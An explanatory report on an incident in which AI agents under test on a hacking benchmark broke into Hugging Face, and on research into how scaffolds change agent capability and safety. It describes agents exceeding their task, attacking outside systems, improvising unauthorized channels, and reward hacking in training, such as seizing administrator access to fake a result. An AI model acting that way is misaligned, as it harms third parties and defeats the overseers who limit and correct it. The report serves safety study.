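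Joshua Saxe, a co-founder of Abundant Security, told Scientific American that OpenAI probably should have found a way to air-gap the test, but that the testing was "totally normal" and the industry had done it for years. Saxe said the models had become more capable. If the industry's setups stayed much the same while the results got worse, the setup can't be the whole explanation. But Saxe admitted not knowing the details of OpenAI's setup, and the long budgets and shared service may have mattered as much as the stronger model.

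If the setup is to blame, sound isolation would remove the risk. Agents might still try to get out, but their attempts would fail. Isolation helps less after release, since customers often want an agent because it can reach other systems.

### The argument over the word "rogue"

Much of the public argument in July was about whether the models had "gone rogue". Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that they had not: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, accepted the term in a limited sense. He did not think the model had developed malicious goals, but said hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to finish the task. The test's instructions support Hobbhahn's view, though Woodward is right that the agents' goal came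 from the test.

Khlaaf rejects the word "rogue" altogether. In July posts quoted by Common Dreams, she wrote that talk of rogue AI keeps people from telling autonomy apart from "faulty reward functions". She added that few people understand the limits of sandboxing or the "tools and scaffolding" that developers give an AI. She told PBS that talk of autonomy and intent lets OpenAI avoid responsibility while advertising its models as powerful.

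Her explanation of the agents' conduct is nonetheless close to the anonymous employee's. She says they pursued an objective OpenAI had trained them to pursue, and worked together because developers train agents to collaborate. Someone could accept this explanation and still conclude that the risk lies in the trained model. Khlaaf's disagreement with Ladish is therefore partly about whom to blame and whether the word "intent" applies, and experiments on scaffolds will not resolve those questions.

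She also disputes the evidence. The agents' messages reminded her of hacking forums from the early 2000s, so their talk of a "collective" might be imitation of text in the models' training data. METR did not examine that data, so it cannot rule this out. Her complaint that METR saw only reasoning and messages, without system logs, is too strong, because METR's transcripts also recorded the agents' actions. The agents did break into Hugging Face, even if their talk was imitation.

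Casey Newton makes that last point in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, writing that a company under attack won't much care where the AI got the idea. Newton, who discloses being engaged to an Anthropic employee, argues that AI companies can be responsible for how their models behave without fully controlling them.

Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at CSET, likewise makes both points. In The Philadelphia Inquirer, Shea-Blymyer calls this the highest level of autonomy seen in a language model carrying out cyber operations, but also compares OpenAI to someone who tells a student to be as bad as possible, locks the room and leaves for the weekend.

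### Where the answers are compatible

An accident can have several necessary causes, in which case there is no need to blame only one. Zvi Mowshowitz's *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace* describes a failure of supervision "on top of the misalignment and infrastructure failures". A less willing model might have stayed within the rules, an air gap might have stopped even a willing one, and auto-review or an attentive monitor could have interrupted the attack partway through.

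OpenAI's two August documents contain some support for every answer. They support both the combination and the scaffold for the same reason, because OpenAI's warning about persistent, collaborating agents applies when safeguards are insufficient, and its account of the production safeguards describes what would make them sufficient. OpenAI also concedes that training reinforced bad habits and that its sandbox had flaws it did not know about.

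The answers conflict when someone claims that one factor accounts for most of the risk. Suppose testers ran an older and a newer model, each in both a production scaffold and a bare test scaffold, and counted the runs in which an agent attacked an outside system. The invented percentages below show roughly what we would expect under three of the answers.

| Where the risk lies | Older model, production scaffold | Older model, test scaffold | Newer model, production scaffold | Newer model, test scaffold |
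|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combination | 1% | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Model | 1% | 1% | 20% | 20% |
| Scaffold | 1% | 20% | 1% | 20% |

In the first row, changing only the scaffold adds one percentage point, and so does changing only the model. Adding both effects to the starting rate gives 3%, but the newer model in the test scaffold reaches 20%. The remaining 17 points are the interaction effect, which the two factors produce only in combination. In the other two rows, the interaction effect is zero.

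A comparison of one model in two scaffolds covers only the last two columns. If the newer model attacks far less often in the production scaffold, that is evidence against the model alone being the cause, but the cause could about equally well be the scaffold alone or the combination. To distinguish between those two, researchers would also have to run the older model in the test scaffold.

The table has no row for the setup because isolation determines whether an attack reaches anyone, and agents could attempt attacks just as often in a sealed sandbox. Someone who blames the setup can therefore accept any row. Their view conflicts instead with that of people such as Wildeford, who told Booth that the world should prepare for a time when even the best containment practices "aren't really good enough".

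### Five factual questions

Some of the dispute is about blame and the meaning of words. The rest turns on five questions that evidence could help answer:

1. **Does a stronger model gain more from a scaffold than a weaker one?** The claim that the combination adds a risk of its own is most convincing if it does. If scaffolds help all models about equally, testers could estimate the danger of a new model from results with older ones.
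2. **Does a scaffold change how a model behaves?** Ladish's argument suggests that the willingness to break rules would survive a change of scaffold. OpenAI's case for its production safeguards depends on that willingness falling sharply.
3. **Can many long-running agents do what one cannot?** If they can, tests of single agents will understate the danger. The agents' success might instead have come mostly from the amount of computing power they used, in which case one agent with a large enough budget could match them.
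4. **Was the test setup to blame, and what would stricter isolation cost?** Khlaaf and Forrester think basic precautions would have prevented the harm. Their answer is less useful if agents can get around those precautions, or if a sealed environment makes the tests much less informative.
5. **Does being unreleased add to the danger?** A pre-release model may be riskier because its training is unfinished or because developers run it with fewer safeguards. It may also just be the first place where a new capability appears, and then the same danger would reach customers on release.

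## Whether a stronger model gains more from a scaffold

If stronger models gain more from a scaffold, results with older models will understate what a new one can do. In published experiments, stronger models tend to gain less from a richer scaffold on routine tasks and more on some difficult ones. There is much less evidence on hacking and other dangerous tasks. All of these experiments measure what agents can do, but a scaffold may also change what they tend to do.

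### Measuring the interaction effect

Take an old model and a new one, and test each on the same tasks, once in a plain chat and once as an agent. If R is the success rate, the interaction effect is

I = R(new, agent) − R(new, chat) − R(old, agent) + R(old, chat).

The first two terms give the new model's gain from the scaffold, and the last two subtract the old model's gain. A positive I means the new model gained more.

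Suppose, using invented numbers, that the old model succeeds 2% of the time in chat and 10% as an agent, while the new model succeeds 4% of the time in chat and 40% as an agent. The scaffold adds 8 percentage points to the old model's success rate and 36 to the new model's, so I is 28 points. Adding the separate effects of the scaffold (8 points) and the better model (2 points) to the original 2% predicts 12% for the new agent, which is 28 points below its 40% success rate.

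If the two effects multiply, the new agent's predicted success rate is 20%. The scaffold made the old model five times as successful, and in chat the new model is twice as successful as the old one, which gives ten times the old model's 2% in chat. The new agent's actual rate of 40% is well above this prediction too, so there is an interaction whether the effects are added or multiplied.

But if the new agent had succeeded only 20% of the time, its success rate would have been 8 points higher than addition predicts and exactly what multiplication predicts. Two researchers could then disagree about whether the same four numbers show an interaction. Logistic regression, a common statistical method, multiplies odds instead of rates and would predict about 18%.

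Addition is usually the better scale for estimating harm. If someone runs 1,000 agents, a success rate of 20% instead of the 12% that addition predicts means 80 more successes, even if multiplication would have predicted them. Ratios are also unreliable near zero, where going from one success to two counts as doubling. But addition is limited by a ceiling, since a model that already succeeds 90% of the time can't gain more than 10 percentage points, however good the scaffold is.

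Researchers usually compare a richer scaffold with a simple one rather than with a plain chat, because a model without tools cannot attempt most of the tasks. The same formula then measures the benefit of a better scaffold, which may be much smaller than the benefit of having any scaffold.

### Why the length of a task matters

A small difference in how reliably two models complete each step can become a large difference in how often they finish a long task. Suppose a task has 20 steps, the agent must get every step right, and success on one step doesn't affect the next. A model that is 90% reliable on each step finishes the task about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), while a model that is 98% reliable finishes about 67% of the time.

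This doesn't yet tell us which model gains more from a better scaffold. Suppose that a better scaffold halves both models' errors, raising their reliability on each step to 95% and 99%:

| Steps in the task | Old model, simple scaffold | Old model, better scaffold | New model, simple scaffold | New model, better scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.2% | 35.8% | 66.8% | 81.8% |
| 100 | under 0.1% | 0.6% | 13.3% | 36.6% |

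The same improvement helps the older, weaker model more on the 20-step task, where it gains 24 points and the new model gains 15. On the 100-step task, the new model gains 23 points and the old model gains less than one, because the old model is too unreliable to finish 100 steps with or without help.

In real tasks, some steps are harder than others, one mistake can cause several more, and there may be more than one route to the goal. Agents also recover from many of their mistakes. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 192 signs of failure during hard command-line tasks. Agents most often responded by diagnosing the problem or patching it, and this worked in 116 of 133 cases. The calculation above treats every error as fatal, so it exaggerates how fast success falls as tasks get longer.

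A stronger model's relative advantage does not always grow with task length, as it would if errors simply compounded. In *AgentSynth*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) built desktop computer tasks at six levels of difficulty by chaining together more and more small subtasks. In the same scaffold, GPT-5.1 succeeded on 62% of the easiest tasks and GPT-4.1 on 36%. On the hardest level, the rates were 14% and 10%, so the stronger model's relative advantage shrank from about 1.7 times to 1.4. However, each level had only 50 tasks, so the difference on the hardest level is just two tasks.

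### Routine tasks, where weaker models often gain more

Xie and colleagues also compared models with and without a full scaffold. Without it, the model saw a screenshot and its earlier thoughts, and wrote code for the next mouse or keyboard action. The full scaffold, Agent S3, added planning and checks on intermediate steps. It roughly doubled how often the two weaker models, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, succeeded on the easiest level.

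o4-mini's score doubled from a low base, since the bare model had solved only 18% of those tasks. A stronger model that started at 45% could gain as many points without coming close to doubling its score. The bare models were also already acting step by step on a computer, so the comparison leaves out part of what a scaffold provides.

The evidence from software repair is clearer. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran ten Qwen and DeepSeek models in two scaffolds. Mini-SWE-agent offers little more than a command line, while OpenCode is a full product with more tools and ways of managing a long history. When the task was to fix a reported bug, OpenCode's advantage fell from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.67 with the strongest, so the interaction effect between those two models is about −3 points.

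Public leaderboard results that Hu and colleagues collected show a steeper decline. OpenHands, another rich scaffold, beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 5.5 with Claude 4 Sonnet. But OpenCode hardly helped the weakest of the DeepSeek models, helped those in the middle much more, and led by less than a point with the strongest. The middle models may have gained the most because the weakest couldn't use the extra tools and the strongest no longer needed them.

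*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar tendency across ten models and seven scaffolds. On 274 simulated work tasks, models with higher average scores varied less between scaffolds. GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model that took part in the July test, scored between 66.5 and 73.1 out of 100 in all seven. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, ranged from 25.9 to 65.1.

Those scores include partial credit, which hides some of the scaffold's effect on strong models. When Yao and colleagues counted only tasks the agent fully completed, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate differed by about 9 points between its best and worst scaffolds. Full completion seems the better measure for intrusions, because an agent that gets most of the way into a system hasn't broken in.

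These results support Barnett and Thiergart's 2024 guess that future models might rely less on scaffolds. But part of the reason may be specific to the tasks. Hu and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained recent models heavily on bug repair, which would reduce the models' need for help with it.

### Harder tasks, where stronger models sometimes gain more

Hu and colleagues also tested the same ten models on less familiar work and found nearly the opposite. When the models had to write entire programs from scratch, only the newest ones consistently did better in OpenCode than in the simple scaffold. In a separate test, where they had to complete open-ended tasks using existing code, the benefit also appeared only once models in each family had passed a certain level of ability.

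Switching from mini-SWE-agent to OpenCode substantially raised the newest models' scores on the full set of 200 program-writing tasks, from 42.9 to 51.7 for Qwen3.7-Max and from 45.1 to 52.5 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The comparison with weaker models is less certain because it rests on samples of 70 and 54 tasks. But it matches the step calculation, in which stronger models gain more where weaker ones mostly fail regardless of the scaffold.

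Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested whether stronger models depend less on scaffolds, and preregistered the prediction that they would. GAIA is a set of questions that require web research, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds: a simple loop, one that split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and one that wrote a full plan before acting. Starace planned for each model to attempt 139 questions three times in each scaffold, and 5,907 of the 6,255 planned runs finished.

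The table gives the gap between each Claude model's best and worst scaffold, in percentage points. A software fault made many of the Claude models' runs fail, mostly in the two more structured scaffolds, so Starace reported results with and without the affected runs.

| Model, from weakest to strongest | Easier questions, affected runs removed | Harder questions, affected runs removed | Harder questions, all runs |
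|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |

On the easier questions, the prediction held for these three models. On the harder ones, Opus 4.7 had the largest gap of all, scoring 56% in the simple loop and 84% in the planner-actor-rater scaffold. A statistical test confirmed that scaffolds affected the five models differently.

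The evidence that the strongest model gained most is weaker than that 28-point gap suggests. With all runs included, Opus 4.7's gap is half as large and smaller than Haiku's. Removing runs that failed for technical reasons is sensible, but these failed because of errors in fetching web pages, so the remaining runs may have been easier than average. The simple loop also had different web tools from the other two scaffolds, and Starace had switched off the models' extended reasoning to control costs.

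The result also doesn't hold consistently across other developers' models. On the harder questions, the gap was 17 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6 for GPT-5.5. Starace concludes that the benefit of the multi-agent scaffold depended more on the model's family than on its capability. This is good evidence against assuming that scaffolds will matter less as models improve, but it doesn't show that they will matter more.

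Stronger models could gain more from scaffolds that use the model to supervise itself. In *Harness-Zero* (2026), a second copy of the model reviews each proposed step and replaces it if necessary. This scaffold raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 1 point and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 4, compared with a scaffold made of ordinary code. It lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score by 1 point and that of Qwen3.6-35B, the weakest of the four, by 12. Qwen3.6-35B replaced 66% of the steps it reviewed, and its changes did more harm than good.

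A scaffold of this kind performs better whenever the model inside it improves. Testers who tried it with a weak model might reject it as useless and miss what it could do with a stronger one.

### Compatibility and chance

Much of the interaction in published results has little to do with model strength. Li and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 on 63 hard command-line tasks. In the OpenHands scaffold, Claude solved 57% and GPT solved 49%. In PI, a leaner scaffold, Claude solved 30% and GPT solved 60%. The formula gives an interaction effect of 38 points, but it would be odd to call this a stronger model gaining more, because which model looks stronger depends on the scaffold.

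The causes can be mundane. PI sets no time limit on a command unless the model specifies one, and 34 runs across two benchmarks got stuck on a final command that never finished. GPT-6 Astra set its own limits on most commands. OpenHands stops a run when an agent keeps repeating a failing action, and it ended 48 Kimi K3 runs because the model kept making the same malformed request. Neither problem is strong evidence of how well a model can reason.

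A large interaction effect can therefore come from a fault that is quick to fix. Such a fault still matters for safety, because a tester who happens to choose the wrong scaffold will underestimate the model. But it is a different problem from a danger that grows as models improve.

Chance accounts for some of the rest. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three scaffolds on software repair tasks, then repeated runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds changed a median of 13% of outcomes, the same share as repeating a run. They calculated that with 45 tasks, researchers would detect a real difference of about 12 points only half the time.

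An interaction effect is even harder to measure than a simple difference because it combines four success rates instead of two. If the rates are independent and equally noisy, the uncertainty is about 1.4 times as large. Several of the studies above ran each combination of model and scaffold only once, so their smaller interactions could easily be noise.

Some scaffold effects are too large and consistent to dismiss. With Qwen3.8-27B, Liu and Han found that OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points on a set of 445 tasks. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks over two runs. No scaffold was consistently best across the models. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* also reports differences of 0 to 8 points between scaffolds running the same model, most of them compatible with no difference. However, some scaffolds used up to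 40 times as much text per solved task as others.

*Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) compares METR's general-purpose scaffolds with those that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models, to check whether METR's scaffolds hold models back. The measure is time horizon, meaning how long a task an agent can complete, judged by how long the task takes a person. Neither developer's scaffold was significantly better. Claude Code was ahead in 50.7% of resampled versions of the data for Opus 4.5, and Codex was ahead in only 14.5% for GPT-5.

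METR's scaffolds already supply tools and a loop, so this result doesn't show that models could do as well without a scaffold. The developers' scaffolds may also have been at a disadvantage, since people mostly use them interactively. METR noticed GPT-5 ending runs by offering further help when there was no user. Still, the result makes it less likely that a polished scaffold would reveal much more ability than testers find with a reasonable one.

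Estimates of how much the model and the scaffold each contribute to an agent's performance differ widely. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran three models in two scaffolds across eight areas of science, with more than 25,000 runs in total. In their statistical model of what predicts success, the AI model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation and the scaffold for 1.5%. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, ran five models in five scaffolds on medical tasks and attributed about a quarter of the variation to scaffolds and their interaction with models.

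The choice of scaffolds probably explains much of the disagreement. Ríos-García and colleagues compared two similar basic loops, whereas Wang and colleagues compared five separate products. Adding a very weak model to either experiment would make the choice of model look more important, and adding a badly broken scaffold would do the same for the choice of scaffold. Such shares depend on which models and scaffolds were tested, and they don't show whether the strongest model gained the most.

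### What is known about hacking tasks

The public scores on ExploitGym, the benchmark behind the July incident, show how much the model matters. They cannot show whether a stronger model gains more from a scaffold, because *ExploitGym* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, gives results for seven models, each in a single scaffold. Agents had two hours for each of the 898 tasks, and the developers' safety filters were off.

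| Model | Scaffold | Solved using the intended flaw | Got the flag by any route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Code | 157 | 226 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 120 | 210 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 54 | 65 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 15 | 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 12 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 7 | 9 |
| GLM-5.1 | Claude Code | 4 | 11 |

In Claude Code, the number of solved tasks ranged from 4 to 157 across models, so a capable scaffold does not guarantee a capable agent. In Codex, replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 more than doubled the number. Mythos Preview had slightly different instructions from the other models, but that seems unlikely to explain its tenfold lead over Opus 4.6. It also benefited more from extra time and was still solving new tasks after two hours, while Opus 4.6 stopped improving within half an hour.

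Each of these models was tested with only one scaffold, so we can't tell how much of GPT-5.5's success depended on Codex, or whether GPT-5.4 depended on it less. Some low scores also reflect effort more than ability. Opus 4.7 solved fewer tasks than the older Opus 4.6, and often gave up early after deciding the flaw was unusable. GPT-5.4 refused 36 times on safety grounds.

Other security testers have also had difficulty separating the model's contribution from the scaffold's. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, says it "cannot precisely quantify the relative contributions of scaffold design and model capability" in its cyber experiments. Irregular, the security testing firm, saw success on its hardest private tasks rise from near zero in mid-2025 to about 60% late that year. Its *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* attributes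 the rise to better reasoning, training data and scaffolds together. Because both models and scaffolds changed between measurements, the figures don't show how much each contributed.

AISI also reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges, simulated networks that agents have to attack in many steps. An earlier version had not completed both. The result fits the idea that a modest improvement in a model can make a large difference on long tasks, though a single case is weak support.

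The closest thing to a proper comparison comes from defensive work. In *Reinforcement Building* (2026), agents used scaffolds that an automated process had adapted to particular models to repair security flaws. A scaffold adapted to one model lowered the success rate of GPT-OSS-120B by 12.2 points but raised that of Gemma-4-31B by 24.5. A scaffold adapted to Gemma itself raised Gemma's rate by 32.2 points. A scaffold's effect on one model is evidently a poor guide to its effect on another, at least for these smaller models.

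### Whether ordinary results carry over

Hacking is more like the harder tasks in these studies than like routine bug repair. It often requires many interdependent steps, and most models still fail most ExploitGym tasks. This gives some reason to expect that stronger models will gain more from a scaffold in hacking, as they did when writing whole programs.

GPT-4 Turbo, however, is weak by current standards and gained 66 percentage points on a benchmark of software flaws after a change of scaffold. A model that started above 34% could not have gained that much. The benchmark covered a narrow kind of problem, but the result shows that weaker models can also make large gains on hacking tasks.

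On ordinary tasks, a scaffold mostly affects whether an agent can finish the work, but on a dangerous task it may also affect whether the model refuses to start. If one scaffold's instructions lead to fewer refusals, the success rate will rise even if the agent's ability is unchanged, and the increase will show up in the formula as a gain from the scaffold.

Whether a stronger model gains more or less from a scaffold can also change as models improve. A task may be out of reach for one generation, barely possible for the next and routine for the one after that. In the step calculation, a better scaffold adds little when the task is out of reach or routine, and most in between. An older model's gain from a scaffold may be least useful for predicting a new model's at the point where a dangerous task first becomes possible, which is the point that especially interests developers.

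## Whether a scaffold changes how a model behaves

Researchers know much less about how a scaffold changes what an agent tries to do than about how it changes what the agent can do. The best evidence is one large experiment on ordinary safety benchmarks and one short comparison by OpenAI, which OpenAI described in little detail. OpenAI's published findings about the internal research model's training suggest that the model had learned some of its July behavior before the test.

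### From a questionnaire to an agent

TrustLLM, a widely cited safety benchmark, includes a scenario in which the model is babysitting and must choose between keeping the child safe and exposing the child to something lethal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young doubt that answers to such questions predict what an agent will do. They judge these questionnaires by a standard from psychology, where a questionnaire about extraversion is useful only if people who score high on it also act like extraverts elsewhere.

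A model's answers would also have to carry over from the situations in the test to those the agent meets in use, which may not happen if the model recognizes a test and behaves differently in it. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concentrate on the step from bare model to agent, and on four differences between the two:

- **Inputs.** A questionnaire is a few lines long. An agent receives a stream of messages, files and tool results, which the scaffold has selected and formatted.
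- **Outputs.** A questionnaire usually offers a few answers. An agent writes its own commands.
- **Interactions.** A questionnaire typically ends with the answer. An agent's action changes its surroundings, and the agent then has to respond to the change.
- **Internal processing.** The scaffold structures the model's reasoning and planning, so the model may not reach its decision in the way it would reach a one-line answer.

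A test that asks a model hypothetical questions assumes that the model can predict its own conduct and will report its predictions honestly. The July transcripts give a reason to doubt this, because many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and then joined the attack. If a questionnaire had asked the same model whether the attack was allowed, it might well have answered correctly.

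None of this shows whether quizzes overstate or understate how dangerously a model would behave as an agent. A model could pick the lethal option in a badly designed quiz and never do anything like it as an agent. Measuring how much a scaffold matters requires giving the same model the same test with and without one.

### A large experiment on ordinary safety benchmarks

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, did this with six models from six developers and scored 60,112 answers across four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The third benchmark tests whether a model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. The fourth tests for sycophancy by having a user state an opinion that the model can either agree with or resist.

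Each model answered the questions directly and in three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model could reason and use a simple tool, such as a calculator, for up to five rounds. In the multi-agent scaffold, one copy of the model answered, a second copy criticized the answer, and the first could then revise it. In map-reduce, the model split the question into parts, answered each part without access to the whole question, and combined the results.

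The table gives the share of safe answers without a scaffold and the change, in percentage points, with each scaffold. Gemini's figures leave out the sycophancy test.

| Model | Safe answers, no scaffold | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
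| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |

Across all models, ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points. Gringras had decided in advance to treat a scaffold as equivalent to none if the difference was within 2 points. Map-reduce lowered the share by 7.3 points, or about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

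Much of that drop occurred because the scaffold changed the questions. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and when a model split a question into parts, it usually left out the answer options. When Gringras reran 200 questions with the options restored, four of the five models tested regained between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, while Llama 4 regained nothing.

Gringras therefore tested the format separately, giving five models 220 matched questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. On sycophancy, 33.7% of multiple-choice answers and 53.3% of open-ended answers were safe, a gap of 19.6 points. The share of safe answers was also higher for open-ended questions on TruthfulQA, by 5.7 points, and on BBQ, by 4.8. An AI model graded the open-ended answers and a simple program graded the multiple-choice ones, so some of each gap may come from the grading.

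Gringras concludes that, on average, how researchers measure safety matters more than the scaffold. That is clearly true of ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold. Map-reduce is a partial exception, because it lowered TruthfulQA scores by 19.3 points, over three times the effect of the format.

The effect also varies widely between models, which the averages don't show. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's share of safe answers from 49.0% to 32.2% and raised Llama 4's from 11.0% to 29.8%. By the formula used above for capabilities, the interaction effect is 35.6 points. Llama 4's share started so low that it could not fall much, which probably explains part of the difference.

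The rest may depend on what each model wrote when it split up the question. Opus mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions in its sub-questions about half the time, and Llama 4 about a quarter of the time. Across the five models, 74.6% of final answers were sycophantic when the sub-questions included such details and 60.3% when they did not. Gringras looked for this pattern only after seeing the results, and the pattern doesn't prove that the details caused the sycophancy. But they could plausibly explain how a scaffold makes one model worse and another better.

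In another experiment, Gringras kept the number of calls to the model fixed and changed only the instructions for reviewing an answer. With mild instructions, BBQ scores moved by no more than 4 points. Aggressive instructions to look for bias lowered accuracy by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 points for Mistral, partly because models started answering "unknown" when the passage contained the answer. The scaffold's instructions affected the results more than the number of calls did.

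These tests are quite different from hacking. A wrong answer about social bias doesn't affect any outside system, and the ReAct scaffold's tools couldn't reach one. Models used those tools in only about a quarter of the runs. Gringras did not test complete commercial scaffolds in the main experiment, and built the testing software largely with Opus 4.6, one of the models tested. Excluding Opus from the results reduces the map-reduce effect to 5.6 points.

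Scaffolds may matter more when the model can act. Gringras cites Yin and colleagues' study of 750 tasks for embodied agents, in which the agent's architecture affected safety more than the choice of model did.

### OpenAI's hundredfold drop

OpenAI's comparison is much closer to the July incident. After the incident, the company built an evaluation that measures how often a model working on ExploitGym compromises infrastructure outside its task. OpenAI reports that this tendency "can drop over 100x" with a production harness and system prompt.

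If that is right, the effect is far larger than any Gringras found, and it would be strong evidence that a model's willingness to break rules depends on where it runs. But OpenAI describes the result in only a few sentences and omits several details that affect its meaning.

**The harness and the prompt changed together.** OpenAI compared its production harness and system prompt with the lighter, more generic prompts it uses for research models. It reports no result for the production prompt in the research harness, or for the production harness with a generic prompt. Gringras's experiment with review instructions suggests that wording alone can have a large effect. If the prompt caused most of the difference here, other developers could get much of the benefit by copying it, and could just as easily lose that benefit by leaving it out.

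The production harness could also have lowered the rate by withholding tools or requiring approval for certain actions, so some agents may have been just as willing to attack but less able to. OpenAI calls its measure a propensity but does not say whether it counted blocked attempts.

OpenAI does not name the model it evaluated. The obvious candidate is the internal research model, but OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated and encrypted that model after the incident, so the evaluation may have used GPT-5.6 Sol or another model. If the tested model was already less prone to attack, a hundredfold drop would not show that the same prompt could have restrained the model behind most of the July intrusion.

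OpenAI's summary and one passage of its technical report refer to the ChatGPT harness, but another passage refers to the Codex harness and gives the result as a fall to less than 1% of the baseline. The figures match, so these are probably descriptions of the same experiment, but ChatGPT and Codex are different products.

OpenAI doesn't give the underlying rates, so a hundredfold drop could be from 50% to 0.5% or from 1% to 0.01%. It also doesn't give the number of runs, which matters because measuring a rare event takes many runs. If agents attacked in 20% of baseline runs, a hundredfold drop would bring the rate to 0.2%. To be 95% confident that the true rate was no higher than that, OpenAI would need about 1,500 production runs without an attack.

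OpenAI describes the experiments as preliminary, and "can drop" may refer to the best of several results. The company does not say whether the agents had the long budgets of the July test or could read messages from other agents. In a September revision of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI also acknowledged that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

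Even so, the missing details would have to change the result greatly to eliminate a difference this large. If the true reduction were only tenfold, the scaffold and prompt would still matter a lot.

At OpenAI's scale, a hundredfold reduction might also not have prevented a break-in. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face. A proportional reduction would have left seven, which could still have broken in. There might instead have been no attackers, since agents depended on each other's discoveries, or more than seven if a few willing agents had recruited the rest.

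The result is also puzzling because the July agents already had instructions to use only the specified flaw. But those instructions presented the limit as a scoring rule, whereas OpenAI's Codex prompts directly encourage a model to stay within bounds. This difference may explain why one set of instructions worked so much better, but OpenAI has not published a test of it.

### What training had already taught the model

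OpenAI developed the internal research model with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes the behavior that earned high rewards more likely. If a model can earn a high reward by breaking the rules, training can make it more likely to break them.

Agents had resorted to hacking on tasks that had nothing to do with it. In one, an agent had to publish a post on a mock social media site and make it show a particular update time. The site had no way to set the time, so the agent explored its surroundings, gained administrator access to the machine and changed the time. It received a positive reward.

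OpenAI says it tries to fix faulty tasks, but that at the scale of its training some will always slip through. A simple model shows why even a few can do damage. Let *p* be the chance that an agent takes a forbidden route, *c* its average reward when it does, and *h* its average reward when it keeps to the rules. Its expected reward is then

J = pc + (1 − p)h.

Suppose training adjusts a single number θ that controls this choice, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The slope that training follows is

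dJ/dθ = p(1 − p)(c − h).

Training makes cheating more likely whenever cheating's success rate, *c*, is higher than honest work's, *h*. If honest work succeeds 80% of the time on a sound task and cheating succeeds 50% of the time, *c* − *h* is −0.3, and training discourages cheating. On a broken task, honest work never succeeds, so *h* is zero. Even if cheating works only 5% of the time, *c* − *h* is +0.05, and training encourages it. The change is proportional to p(1 − p), so it is small while cheating is rare and speeds up as cheating becomes more common.

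If sound tasks greatly outnumber broken ones and the agent can't tell them apart, training still discourages cheating overall. But an agent can often tell when a file is missing or a link is dead. It can then learn to look for ways around the rules only when a task is broken. Tests made up of sound tasks would miss this behavior almost entirely.

Real training adjusts billions of numbers, so this is only a sketch. But it fits OpenAI's finding that models were especially likely to probe their surroundings when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or not working.

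Agents had also crossed boundaries on broken tasks in training runs two months before the attack. On May 8, an agent could not open the online files it needed for a spreadsheet task and tried to break into the shared software service to reach them. On May 12, another agent needed a protein database that was unavailable and left a note asking other agents for it. The July agents behaved similarly when they got stuck, but the consequences were far greater.

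OpenAI found the increases in probing and in serious unauthorized communication by using AI monitors to review the reasoning and actions of models during past training. The overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant, and only the more serious kind, such as sharing data agents were not supposed to share, became more common.

OpenAI thinks the communication began as a side effect of legitimate training. OpenAI teaches models to cooperate through a collaboration tool when several agents share a task, and some models began to improvise their own channels when they did not have it. Training then rewarded some of the results.

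These trends fit the reinforcement explanation but do not prove it. A model also becomes more capable during training, so it may find more opportunities to probe. Its surroundings may also change, because earlier agents leave notes that give later ones more to find and reply to. OpenAI has not published a comparison with a similar training run in which cheating earned no reward.

No outsider has checked these findings. METR's investigation did not cover training, although The Decoder reports that METR had called for investigations into how training and deployment conditions produce the motives behind such incidents.

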